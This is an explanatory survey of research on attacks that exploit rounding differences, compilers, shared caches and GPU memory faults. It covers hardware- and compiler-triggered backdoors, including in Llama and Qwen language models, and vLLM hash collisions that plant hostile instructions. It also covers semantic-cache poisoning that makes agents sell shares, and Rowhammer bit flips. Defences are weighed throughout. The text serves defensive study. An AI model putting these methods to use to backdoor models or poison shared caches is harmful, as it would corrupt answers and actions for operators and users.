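Möller and colleagues conclude that a trained model computes a slightly different function on each type of hardware. These functions almost always give the same label, so an attacker has to get an input into the narrow region where the labels differ.

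### Chimera examples

An attacker who can't change the model has to move the input. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, call the result a Chimera example. Let hᵢ(x) be the label that the model gives to x when library i does the arithmetic. A Chimera example is a valid input x for which

hᵢ(x) ≠ hⱼ(x) for every pair of different libraries i and j

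With three libraries, the same image must therefore get three different labels, and the researchers show several that do.

Requiring the image to be valid makes the problem much harder. In an ordinary image file, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. After scaling to the range from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change is about 0.004, which is roughly 66,000 ULPs for a value between 0.5 and 1. The attacker therefore can't approach the decision boundary in tiny steps, and has to find a combination of coarse changes to many pixels that puts the image between the boundaries of two libraries.

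The search begins with a normal image and spends 2,000 steps moving it close to a boundary on one library. After that, each library gets a different target label. In every round, the attacker does the following:

1. Round the current image to valid colour values.
2. Run the rounded image on every library and compute, for each, which changes to the pixels would favour that library's target label.
3. Move the unrounded image by the average of those changes.

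The attacker's changes push the image towards a different label for each library, so it ends up near the boundary between those labels. The attacker stops when the rounded image is a Chimera example, or gives up after 3,000 iterations. Computing the changes from the rounded image helps most where the differences are smallest. For CPU libraries on one of the datasets, it produced about 2.2 times as many Chimera examples as using the unrounded image.

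Möller and colleagues assume the attacker has the model's weights and can run every library involved. They tested five CPU libraries (OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL and Apple Accelerate) and Nvidia's GPU library, cuBLAS, in 32-bit arithmetic with one image per batch. For each pair of libraries, they tried 1,024 images from each of two small datasets and 128 from ImageNet. An attempt succeeded if the two libraries produced different labels for the image.

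| Dataset | Network | Two CPU libraries | cuBLAS and a CPU library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Two fully connected layers | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Small convolutional network | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | EfficientNetV2-S | 27–44% | 100% |

The jump in the last column appears only for the networks with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and perform a very large number of additions. The researchers found that PyTorch seems to use the same convolution code with all the CPU libraries, so the libraries differ only in the remaining layers. The GPU has its own convolution code. A company that tests an image classifier on ordinary processors and deploys it on GPUs is therefore much more exposed than one that switches between CPU libraries.

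Adversarial examples made with a standard method rarely had this effect, although they also lie near a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, switching between two CPU libraries changed none of their predicted labels, and switching from a CPU library to cuBLAS changed only 1.8%.

### How large the gaps are, and how to hide them

To test how precisely an attacker must choose an input, Möller and colleagues added random noise to their Chimera examples and checked whether the libraries still produced different predictions. Nearly every example lay in a small region of similar inputs with the same property. These regions rarely extended beyond 100 units in the last place (ULPs) for CPU libraries, but some reached 100,000 ULPs for cuBLAS on CIFAR-10.

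A pocket of 100 ULPs is far smaller than one step in a pixel's brightness. If a website resizes or recompresses an uploaded image before classifying it, a Chimera example of this kind would probably stop working, unless the attacker included that processing in the search. The researchers did not test this.

In the proposed defence, the operator adds a small amount of noise to every input before classifying it. A random number generator computes the noise from the input and the operator's secret key, so the same input always gets the same noise and the same answer. An attacker without the key can't predict where the noise will move an image. On CIFAR-10, noise of up to 100,000 ULPs, at most about one and a half brightness steps, had no measurable effect on accuracy.

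Möller and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew everything except the key and had practised against the noise using their own key. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to zero for cuBLAS on CIFAR-10 and from 19% to zero on Fashion-MNIST. With CPU libraries on CIFAR-10, 0.7% of attempts still succeeded. They report no test on ImageNet, where the attack was most successful.

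The noise stops an attacker from reliably placing an image in a pocket where the libraries disagree, though an ordinary image can still fall into one by chance. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered images so that it learns to resist them, was less effective. It reduced the attack's success by 30 to 40%, and the attacker could recover some of that loss with a longer search.

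### Backdoors that depend on the GPU

An attacker who supplies the model can move its decision boundary instead of altering the image. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues assume that the victim downloads the model, tests it on one type of GPU and deploys it on another. The attacker picks a target image and wants the model to misclassify it only on the deployment hardware. If someone later investigates the mistake on a development machine, the model gives the correct answer.

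The attacker can't train the model directly for this, because rounding differences jump about erratically and provide no gradient to follow. The method therefore has two steps. The first reduces the target image's margin on one GPU by adjusting the weights θ to minimize

loss = α(highest logit − second-highest logit) + β max(highest other logit − original class's logit, 0) + γ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term brings the two leading classes close to a tie. The second is positive only if another class overtakes the original one, so it keeps the image in its original class. The third penalizes changes to the original weights θ₀, which limits the effect on other images.

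At this point the two GPUs usually still agree. In the second step, the attacker tries many small modifications in the hope that one will separate them. One type of modification renumbers the values that pass between two consecutive layers. If the next layer computes

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃

the attacker can reorder the weights in both layers so that it computes

w₃z₃ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

The exact result stays the same, but the rounding changes, possibly differently on each GPU. The other type of modification flips five bits in the model's stored weights, which also changes the exact result slightly.

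In each round, the attacker makes 128 versions of each type and runs the target image through them on both GPUs. The attacker discards any version that keeps less than 95% of the original performance. If no remaining version gives different labels on the two GPUs, the attacker goes back to the first step, for up to six rounds.

### Results on five GPUs

Möller and colleagues used an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and a 40-gigabyte partition of an A100 like one a cloud provider might rent out. The models were ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer (ViT), all image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each model and pair of GPUs, they attacked 100 randomly chosen images.

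The attack failed only for ResNet on the whole A100 and the partition, where its results were identical bit for bit, so there was no difference to exploit. For all other pairs, the researchers report success rates above 94% in 32-bit arithmetic. This seems slightly too high for ViT, because its average over all pairs that include an H100 was 94%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so some of those pairs must have been lower. ResNet and EfficientNet reached 100%. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

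Switching to higher-precision 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated accidental variation in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but these results show that it doesn't stop an attacker who can shrink the margin to match the smaller errors.

The small margin also accounts for much of the attack's success. On ViT, the first step alone worked 56% of the time. Adding the reordering raised this to 90%, adding the bit flips instead raised it to 94%, and using both gave 96%. The attacker can alter a part of the model that computes identically on both GPUs, because the change shifts the values that reach later layers, where the GPUs do differ. Changing only ViT's first layer worked 95% of the time, although that layer gives identical results on some of the GPU pairs.

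Adding more target images makes the attack harder, because the attacker must bring each one close to a boundary without spoiling the rest of the model. The success rate stayed above 50% with up to four images, and the researchers consider the attack ineffective with more than four.

In a further test, the attacker wanted one GPU to misclassify the image while all the others classified it correctly.

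| GPU that should give the wrong label | ViT | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 64% | 99% | 94% |
| A100 | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| A100 partition | 93% | – | 94% |
| A40 | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 66% | 96% | 99% |

The two A100 rows are the most surprising, since the whole GPU and the partition use the same chip. For ViT and EfficientNet, renting a partition instead of the whole GPU changed the rounding enough to activate a backdoor. An operator might not consider this a hardware change, and so might not repeat any tests.

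The attack gives limited control. It works only on a few images that the attacker chose in advance, and the method doesn't specify which wrong label they get. The image must also arrive almost unchanged. The backdoors kept working under random noise of up to about 1,000 ULPs, which is much smaller than a single brightness step, but quickly stopped working beyond that. The attack is therefore better suited to someone who sends the image themselves, for example to get it past a filter, than to someone who wants to harm people uploading their own photographs.

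### Removing a hardware-triggered backdoor

Changing the batch size or numerical precision does not reliably stop the attack. When Möller and colleagues filled batches of various sizes with copies of the target image, the success rate stayed near 100%, fell to about 50% or 20%, or dropped almost to zero, depending on the model, the GPUs and the batch size. Converting a 32-bit model to run partly in 16 bits left about 25% of the backdoors working in ViT, 20% in EfficientNet and 10% in ResNet.

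Batch-invariant kernels wouldn't necessarily help either, because the order of additions can still differ between two types of GPU.

Changing the weights is much more effective at disabling the backdoors. The researchers fine-tuned the models, briefly continuing their training on batches of 256 clean images. After one step, 6% of the backdoors still worked in ViT, 0.3% in ResNet and none in EfficientNet. After three steps, fewer than 1% worked in any model. This is plausible because the target image is so close to the boundary that almost any movement of the boundary leaves it clearly on one side.

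Fine-tuning is also an easy defence for an operator who has the weights and some suitable training data, though the operator must then recheck the model's quality. The experiments did not include an attacker who expected the fine-tuning. Such an attacker might look for a version of the attack that survives it, but would not know which images the operator will use.

### Backdoors that appear after compilation

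Hardware isn't the only thing that often changes between testing and deployment. Many operators test a model in PyTorch and then compile it to make it faster. A compiler often merges several operations into one. For example, it may replace

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but the shorter version rounds fewer times.

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) first tested whether compilation changes the outputs of normal models. They ran 100 random test images through each of three classifiers before and after compilation, using three compilers on both a CPU and a GPU. Compilation always changed the scores, by no more than about a millionth, but never changed the labels. An operator who ran the same check would reasonably conclude that compilation is safe.

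They then built a model that passes such checks and contains a backdoor only after an official, unmodified compiler compiles it. The trigger is a small square of pixels that the attacker can add to any image. The square has no effect before compilation, but afterwards the model gives any image containing it a label that the attacker chose.

The attack relies on an activation function, a step between layers that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The attacker proceeds as follows:

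1. Split the model at its first activation function.
2. Design the square so that it produces larger numbers just before the split than any clean image does.
3. Measure those numbers before and after compilation, and subtract a threshold that lies between them.
4. Train the rest of the model to choose the attacker's label when a number exceeds the threshold, and the correct label otherwise.

Suppose an image with the square produces 8.000000 before compilation and 8.000001 afterwards. If the attacker subtracts 8.000000, the activation function outputs 0 in the original model and 0.000001 in the compiled one. Clean images produce smaller numbers, which the subtraction makes negative and the activation function then sets to zero in both versions. A relative difference of about one part in eight million thus becomes a difference between zero and a positive number, and the attacker trains the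 later layers to respond to it. The real attack uses many such numbers, because a single one may not separate the two versions for every image.

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime. The square produced the attacker's label about as often as chance before compilation, and for 96.6 to 100% of images afterwards. On clean images, the compiled and uncompiled versions gave the same label at least 99.9% of the time. Both were 0.3 to 3 percentage points less accurate than a clean model, but a victim could notice this only by comparing them with a clean model.

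Four existing backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models about as harmless as clean ones, which isn't really a failure because the square has no effect before compilation. Running the detectors on the compiled program may be difficult, because some of them need gradients and compilation usually removes the functions that compute them.

The attacker should know which compiler the victim uses. Models prepared for one compiler sometimes worked with others, but the results varied widely. An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to a single setting. In one test, the square succeeded 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and at chance level in the five other settings.

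### Near-ties in popular models

Chen and colleagues also searched untampered models for inputs whose label changes after compilation. They took 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face and used gradients to find inputs whose two highest logits were almost equal. When compilation changed the label of such an input, they replaced its less important pixels with random values, as long as the label still changed at least 80% of the time. They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and 31 of the 100 models had one.

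This shows that some widely used models have exploitable near-ties, but "backdoor" is a strong word for them. The natural triggers are large patterns built around a tie between two classes, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They don't let an attacker choose the label of an arbitrary photograph by adding a small square to it. They are more like Chimera examples, with a compiler in place of a second library.

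Fine-tuning is less effective here than against hardware-triggered backdoors. In three of the deliberately altered models, it reduced the square's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% in clean models. The attack may be harder to remove because the later layers have learned a response to the square, whereas a hardware-triggered backdoor depends only on a very small margin. Fine-tuning also didn't remove the natural triggers. A formal proof that compilation preserves a model's behaviour would help, but existing methods address logical errors and don't cover rounding.

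### Compiled language models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, adapted both kinds of attack to language models with one to three billion parameters. In one version, the attacker trains a small set of additional weights so that, on a prompt chosen in advance, the correct token and a wrong one are close to a tie. Training stops when the compiled and uncompiled models choose different tokens. In a test on a Llama model, this adjustment alone succeeded 62.5% of the time.

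The other version uses a trigger that works on many prompts and, like the image attack, a threshold before an activation function. Wang and colleagues tested it on two Llama and two Qwen models. The tasks were to pick a tool for a computer task, judge whether a robot's action is safe, judge whether a medical treatment is safe, and label the sentiment of a film review. Each had only two possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No".

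With Inductor, a component of PyTorch's compiler that merges operations, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 90% of cases on average. Averages for individual combinations of model and task ranged from 70 to 100%. Without compilation, the models answered correctly in 93% of cases despite the trigger. All the models answered every prompt without the trigger correctly.

The results for a second compilation setting, CUDAGraphs, are less convincing. The researchers report an average success rate of about 74%, but the figures in their table average 61%. In the same table, the models answered only 58% of the triggered prompts correctly without compilation. Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so the trigger seems to have confused the models whether or not they were compiled. In a separate test, a Llama model prepared for Inductor had an average success rate of only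 34% with CUDAGraphs.

It is also unclear how an ordinary customer would use the trigger, because it consists of embedding values, the numbers the model uses to represent tokens, and these don't have to correspond to any text a person could type. An attacker who supplies the model might be able to assign those values to an unusual token, but the experiments don't show this.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which an uncompiled model opens by refusing a hacking request and the compiled model opens by agreeing to help, but both then offer a strategy in the same words. The compiler changed the first sentence of the answer, but the example doesn't show that the model was safe before compilation.

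These experiments cover small models and short answers. *FloatDoor* (2026) extends the idea to Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters and to a wider range of hardware. It builds backdoors that depend on the platform, and examines rounding differences on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs, and CPUs from AMD, Intel, AWS, Alibaba and Apple. It also tests the backdoors against LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues' method for reducing rounding differences.

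Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise to inputs, changing the batch size or number format, and fine-tuning before deployment. They call fine-tuning effective but report no measurements for any of these defences on language models. They also recommend keeping the tested configuration as a reference and checking the optimized model's answers against it for large differences. Comparing the two on ordinary test prompts would miss a backdoor that needs a trigger, because both give the same answers without it. The operator would have to compare them on live requests, computing each answer twice and losing much of the speed that compilation was meant to provide.

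## Cached computation returned for the wrong request

A server that reuses earlier work to save time may give the victim the result of a computation it did for someone else. This can cause a much larger error than rounding, which can change an answer only if two candidates were nearly tied. Researchers have caused this deliberately in caches that store the model's internal state for the opening of a prompt and in caches that store finished answers.

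### Two kinds of cache

Many requests to a chatbot begin with the same text, such as the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. A prefix cache keeps the numbers that the model computed for such an opening, so that the next request with the same opening can skip that part of prefill. To find stored openings quickly, vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and gives every block a hash, a short number computed from its content:

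h₁ = hash(None, block 1), h₂ = hash(h₁, block 2), h₃ = hash(h₂, block 3), …

"None" is Python's placeholder for a missing value, used here because the first block has no predecessor. Each hash depends on all the text so far, so equal hashes should mean identical openings. If two different openings have the same hash (a collision), the server loads the wrong state.

A semantic cache can skip the language model altogether. A smaller embedding model turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. For a new question q, the cache looks for a stored question k with

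cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ

Here E(k) and E(q) are the two vectors, and their cosine is 1 if they point the same way. The threshold τ is often about 0.8. If the cache finds a match, it returns the answer stored with k.

A wide margin doesn't protect the victim from a prefix collision or from a false match in a semantic cache. After a prefix collision, the model computes its logits from a different opening, which can change them as much as rewriting the prompt would. After a false match, the cache returns a stored answer, and the model computes no logits for the victim's question.

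### Predictable hashes in vLLM

The affected versions of vLLM computed their hashes with Python's built-in function, which is designed for speed. Python 3.12 made the hash of None a predictable constant, according to the project's February 2025 security advisory (vLLM, 2025). In earlier versions of Python, that hash depended on a memory address that usually changes each time the program starts (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Cache Me, Catch You*). Because the token numbers add no randomness either, every affected server running Python 3.12 gave the same text the same hash. An attacker could therefore search for collisions on their own computer.

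The flaw is officially recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025). vLLM's developers warn that a collision makes the server use a cache generated from different content, which can interfere with later responses. According to the MITRE record, someone who knew which prompts were in use could deliberately fill the cache using a prompt that collides with one of them.

vLLM rated the severity "Low". The detailed rating in AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-25183 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* is consistent with this: the attack is complex, depends on another user's action, and has a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The flaw affects all versions before 0.7.2, and the only known remedy is to upgrade. The upgrade makes collisions hard to predict but doesn't rule them out.

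Accidental collisions are extremely rare. Corgea's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions*, a copy of the advisory, gives an estimate of one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages with an average prompt length of 300. This is easy to reproduce. If the length is in tokens, such a cache holds about 940,000 blocks, and each new request brings about 19 more. With 64-bit hashes spread evenly, the expected number of requests per collision is

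2⁶⁴ / (940,000 × 19) ≈ 10¹²

### A collision in practice

Deliberately finding a collision took little effort. Wu, Ying and colleagues attacked their own server, which ran vLLM 0.6.4 with Python 3.12. They don't give the CVE number, but the version, mechanism and fix all match those in the CVE.

In their attack, a block contains 12 tokens of hostile instructions and four filler tokens that bring its hash to the required value. Python's hash function is reversible, so the attacker can compute about 2³¹ hashes forwards through the first two filler tokens and up to 2³⁴ backwards through the last two, then look for a value that appears in both sets. This covers about 2⁶⁵ combinations for 2⁶⁴ possible hashes, so a match is likely. The search took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about five cents.

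The researchers tested this by running a small open model with the published system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot. The hostile block replaced the block containing the date and told the model to use a fake software package. They report a cache-hit rate of 100%, but not how often the answers named the fake package. The model still processes the rest of the victim's prompt normally, so its answer may differ from both what the attacker's prompt would have produced and what the victim should have received.

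The attacker's request must also arrive before the genuine block is cached, because otherwise the request reuses that block and plants nothing. A busy service keeps its system prompt cached, so the researchers chose the date, because that block changes every day and gives the attacker a brief opportunity.

Researchers have therefore demonstrated exploitation in a laboratory, but there is no evidence of it on a public service. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" in the official record in February 2025.

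Attackers can also use collisions to get their own input past an automated check. In one test, a code-review model flagged a malicious file sent on its own, but missed the problem when the researchers first sent a harmless file whose opening collided with that of the malicious one. The researchers also exploited vLLM's image cache, which identified images by a hash of their pixel values but not their dimensions. Changing the width and height of a dog photograph made it unrecognizable but left its hash the same. After a moderation model found no dog in the distorted version, the original passed too.

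### Planting an answer in a semantic cache

A semantic cache must give similar questions similar keys, or it would rarely find a match. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare these keys to "fuzzy hashes". An attacker therefore doesn't need to break a secure hash function, where collisions are hard to find because changing one character of the text changes the hash completely.

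The researchers derive a lower bound on false matches. If the cache returns a stored answer for a share h of all questions, and the answer is right for a share v, then

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − v/h

For example, if the answer is right for 3% of questions but the cache returns it for 4%, at least a quarter of the matches are wrong. The bound is uninformative when h is no larger than v. It also doesn't show that an attacker can find a useful false match; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

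In these experiments, the attacker is an ordinary user who shares a cache with the victim. The attacker sends a question that makes the model produce a harmful answer but has a vector close to that of a question other people are likely to ask. The server stores the answer and later returns it to someone who asks the expected question. The attacker needs no access to the cache's storage. To check whether the attack has worked, they can send the expected question or measure the response time, the same signal used in attacks that only reveal whether a prompt was cached.

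In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker need only copy the expected question and add text that steers the model towards a different answer. The added text can reverse the answer while changing the vector only slightly. On three cloud services with similarity thresholds of 0.75 or 0.8, the altered questions' average similarity to the expected ones was between 0.78 and 0.94. In one of the paper's scenarios, someone who asks whether their child can take aspirin receives a stored answer that a low dose is safe.

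Zhang, Liu and colleagues start with an unrelated hostile instruction and search for extra tokens that bring its vector close to the victim's. They do most of the search on a public embedding model, so they need few requests to the target. Success rates were above 92% when the public model was the same as the target's embedding model and between 50 and 87% when it was different.

The table shows results for attackers without inside knowledge of the cache. The ranges in the first results column cover different wordings of the attack, and those in the second cover two versions of the search.

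| Cache | Wu, Wang and colleagues: attacker's answer returned | Zhang, Liu and colleagues: planted entry matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache (open source) | 78–94% | 83–87% |
| AWS | 76–87% | 78–81% |
| Microsoft Azure | 85–91% | 87–88% |
| Alibaba | 77–93% | – |
| SemShareKV (reuses internal state for similar prompts) | – | 80–86% |

The attack can still work when the victim words a question differently from what the attacker expected. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested 20 paraphrases of each of 20 questions on GPTCache, and 95.7% of the paraphrases also returned the planted answer. When the attacker tuned the attack using knowledge of the cache, the figure fell to 70.0%, because the tuning fitted the original wording too closely.

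The researchers tested these caching features with mostly default settings, so the results don't show that a particular company's chatbot is vulnerable. Planted answers may also disappear quickly. Alibaba deletes entries after ten seconds by default, and the researchers used the same setting for AWS and Azure. An attacker would have to keep resending the question. Popular questions are the most valuable targets, but the cache is also more likely to hold a genuine answer that matches them more closely.

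The damage can be greater if the cache stores actions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attacked agents, programs in which a model chooses and runs software tools. The share of correct tool choices fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and the share of correct results from 87.0% to 3.2%. (The paper's formulas define 8.7% and 3.2% as the attacker's success rates, but its discussion treats them as accuracy, the only reading that fits.) In a demonstration with a financial agent, a user asked about market news and the agent reused a planted instruction to sell 5,000 shares.

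### Fewer false matches, fewer useful ones

The operator can raise the threshold, but this also rejects genuine paraphrases. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that their attack worked about equally well until the threshold passed 0.95, which they think would probably make the cache less usable. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that planted matches dropped sharply above 0.75, but genuine matches also became rarer.

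How well the attacker could predict the question probably explains much of the difference. In the first study, the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had copied. In the second, the attacker planted hundreds of generated requests to cancel a subscription, and the victims' questions came from a separate set of customer requests. At GPTCache's default threshold of 0.8, an average of 66% of the victims' questions still matched a planted entry. A higher threshold therefore seems to help more when the attacker has to guess the wording.

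Other defences check more than the similarity of the questions. In *LaCache*, by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, which are then compared with the start of the stored one. They report that almost no planted answers passed, while over 90% of useful matches remained. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that a malicious answer differs clearly in meaning and that its opening words show the difference.

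Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that a wrong answer in similar words can therefore pass. Their own defence deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the remainder is closer to the new question. If it is, the deleted part may be the attacker's addition, so the cache also checks whether that part influenced the stored answer. The defence blocked 82.0 to 98.2% of planted entries while rejecting 5% of valid matches, and added at most 0.11 milliseconds per match. Both defences have been tested mainly by their designers, and neither removes the risk entirely.

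### Stronger hashes, separate caches and exact matching

Some remedies work well for prefix caches but do little for semantic ones.

| Measure | Prefix cache | Semantic cache | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret random value in the key | Attacker can't prepare collisions in advance | Most attacks still work | Very low |
| Cryptographic hash (SHA-256) | Finding a collision is infeasible | No help, because similar questions must match | 100–200 nanoseconds per token |
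| Separate cache for each customer | Blocks entries from other customers | Blocks entries from other customers | Fewer matches and more storage |
| Exact matching | No false matches | No false matches between different questions | Small for prefixes, but most useful semantic matches are lost |

According to Wu, Ying and colleagues, vLLM first added an option to include a random value in the hash, and later an option to use SHA-256. They estimate that an attacker who didn't know the random value would have to spend about $88 million on requests to get one collision. SHA-256 takes about ten times as long as the old, weaker hash function, but this adds only 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so there is little reason to keep the old function on a shared server.

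Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested a defense for semantic caches that adds a secret text to every question before computing its vector. It lowered the rate of planted matches by at most 21 percentage points. The secret text shifts the vectors of the attacker's and victim's questions in similar ways, so they often stay close.

Separate caches protect both prefix and semantic caching, but semantic caching loses more of its benefit. A company that sends the same system prompt with every request would probably keep most of the benefit of its prefix cache. A semantic cache saves work mainly when different people ask similar questions, and Wu, Wang and colleagues note that one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly. If a company's users all share one cache, separating it from other companies' caches doesn't protect those users from each other. An operator who separates customers by adding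 their account numbers to the hash also needs a strong hash, because an attacker who can predict a weak one could still search for a collision with another customer's entry.

Exact matching is already practical for prefixes. SGLang looks them up in a tree of the tokens themselves, and Wu, Ying and colleagues list it as free of prefix collisions. To match exactly, a cache of stored answers would have to compare the whole request, including the system prompt and any earlier conversation. An attacker could then plant only an answer that the model had given to the same request, but the cache would be of little use to people who word their questions differently.

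## Memory bit flips and voltage faults caused by another tenant

A program can sometimes change bits in another program's memory without having permission to write to it, even if the two programs use separate caches. If one of those bits belongs to a model's weight, the model uses the damaged weight for every later request until the operator reloads it. On some shared chips, an attacker can also cause errors in the model's calculations by drawing too much power, without changing the model's memory.

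### How Rowhammer changes a bit

DRAM, the main type of computer memory, stores each bit as a small electrical charge. The charges sit in rows and slowly leak away, so the hardware has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading a row also slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program reads the same rows often enough between two refreshes, it can flip a bit in a neighbouring row from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect called Rowhammer.

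Normal memory protection doesn't prevent these bit flips, because the attacker's program reads only its own data. Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions are hard to predict. But a weak cell usually stays weak, so an attacker can test the memory first to find the weak ones. Manufacturers have added a countermeasure that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

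### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The damage depends on which bit flips. The 16-bit format float16 has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m:

value = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

A float16 weight of 0.03125, or 2⁻⁵, has a stored exponent of 10, which is 01010 in binary. If the first of these five bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 11010, or 26, and the weight becomes 2¹¹, or 2,048, which is 65,536 times its original value. The same flip has this effect on almost any weight between −1 and 1, and most weights are in that range. In bfloat16, which has a longer exponent, the factor is about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

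If the weight multiplies an activation of 0.5, the flip raises the product from about 0.016 to 1,024, far more than the rest of the sum. A flip in the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by only 0.1%. Weights stored as 8-bit integers are also less vulnerable, because a flip can only change them to another of the format's 256 values.

### GPUHammer

Researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for years before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed it on a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. It has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They tested four of its many memory banks and found eight bits they could flip.

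They then used individual bit flips to damage five image classifiers with float16 weights. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that each model classified correctly before and after one of the more harmful flips.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% |

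Guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The figures are the worst results from 50 attempts, each of which damaged a different weight, but the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average after only eight attempts. All 50 took about half an hour.

The position of the weak cell mattered more. Lin and colleagues tried four of the eight flips on the models. Two hit the first exponent bit and ruined every model. The other two hit the fraction and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the flips they found fell on the first exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did little harm to 32-bit models.

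The experiment assumes that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU and keep data in the same memory bank. The attacker must be able to run their own programs on the GPU, and the victim's software must reuse freed memory in a predictable way. Error correction, an optional feature that repairs flipped bits, must be off. The researchers found no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU that uses a different type of memory, HBM.

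### Stronger attacks in 2026

Later attacks depend less on chance because they take control of the GPU's memory instead of relying on a flip to hit a useful weight. A GPU uses page tables to record where each program's data is. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, flipped bits in the attacker's own page table, which let the attacker read and write any data on an A6000. They then changed a single instruction in Nvidia's matrix multiplication library, which lowered the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to 0% without changing their weights.

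An attacker with this much access could presumably also rewrite chosen weights, and so control the answers much more precisely. GPUBreach also gave the attacker full control of the host computer, so it threatens even single-customer machines if the customer runs an untrusted program. The attack still assumes that error correction is off, but the researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with it off by default.

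Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also corrupt page tables to take over the host. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, so cheaper consumer cards are also vulnerable.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) removed the assumption that error correction is off. They first found a way to disturb memory much more intensely, which greatly increased the number of bit flips with error correction still off.

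| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

These rates come from tests on a few banks, but the increase is far too large for the choice of banks to explain. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall close together, which defeats error correction. The A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the GPU repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the GPU "repairs" the wrong bit and continues with corrupted data.

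When the researchers turned error correction on and attacked four banks of the A6000's memory, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect. They could cause about one detected, uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. If each recovery takes around 20 minutes, as the paper assumes for cloud servers, the GPU is unavailable for almost a quarter of the time.

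A crash is usually better for a customer than a wrong answer, but the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after it detects an error, and the researchers showed that this is long enough to take over the host in some configurations. The undetected error allowed a takeover without this time limit. Preparing the attack took four days on a machine that no other customer was using.

The researchers found no flips on the GPUs they tested that use HBM or newer versions of GDDR6. Large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use HBM, so these results don't show that a major chatbot is vulnerable. They matter more to people who rent workstation GPUs, often to run smaller models.

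Nvidia confirmed the original problem in 2025 and recommends turning on error correction. After the GPUBreach disclosure, Nvidia said it might update its security notice, and Google paid the researchers a $600 reward. The GPUThor researchers told Nvidia in April 2026 that error correction wasn't enough. Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new notice.

### Planting a backdoor with one flip

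A classifier that is almost always wrong would soon attract attention, and so would the damage from several attacks on language models. *SBFA* (2025) describes breaking a language model with a single bit flip, and *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flipping bits in the routers of mixture-of-experts models to make them generate text endlessly. These attacks cause general damage, but an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to leave the rest of the model working.

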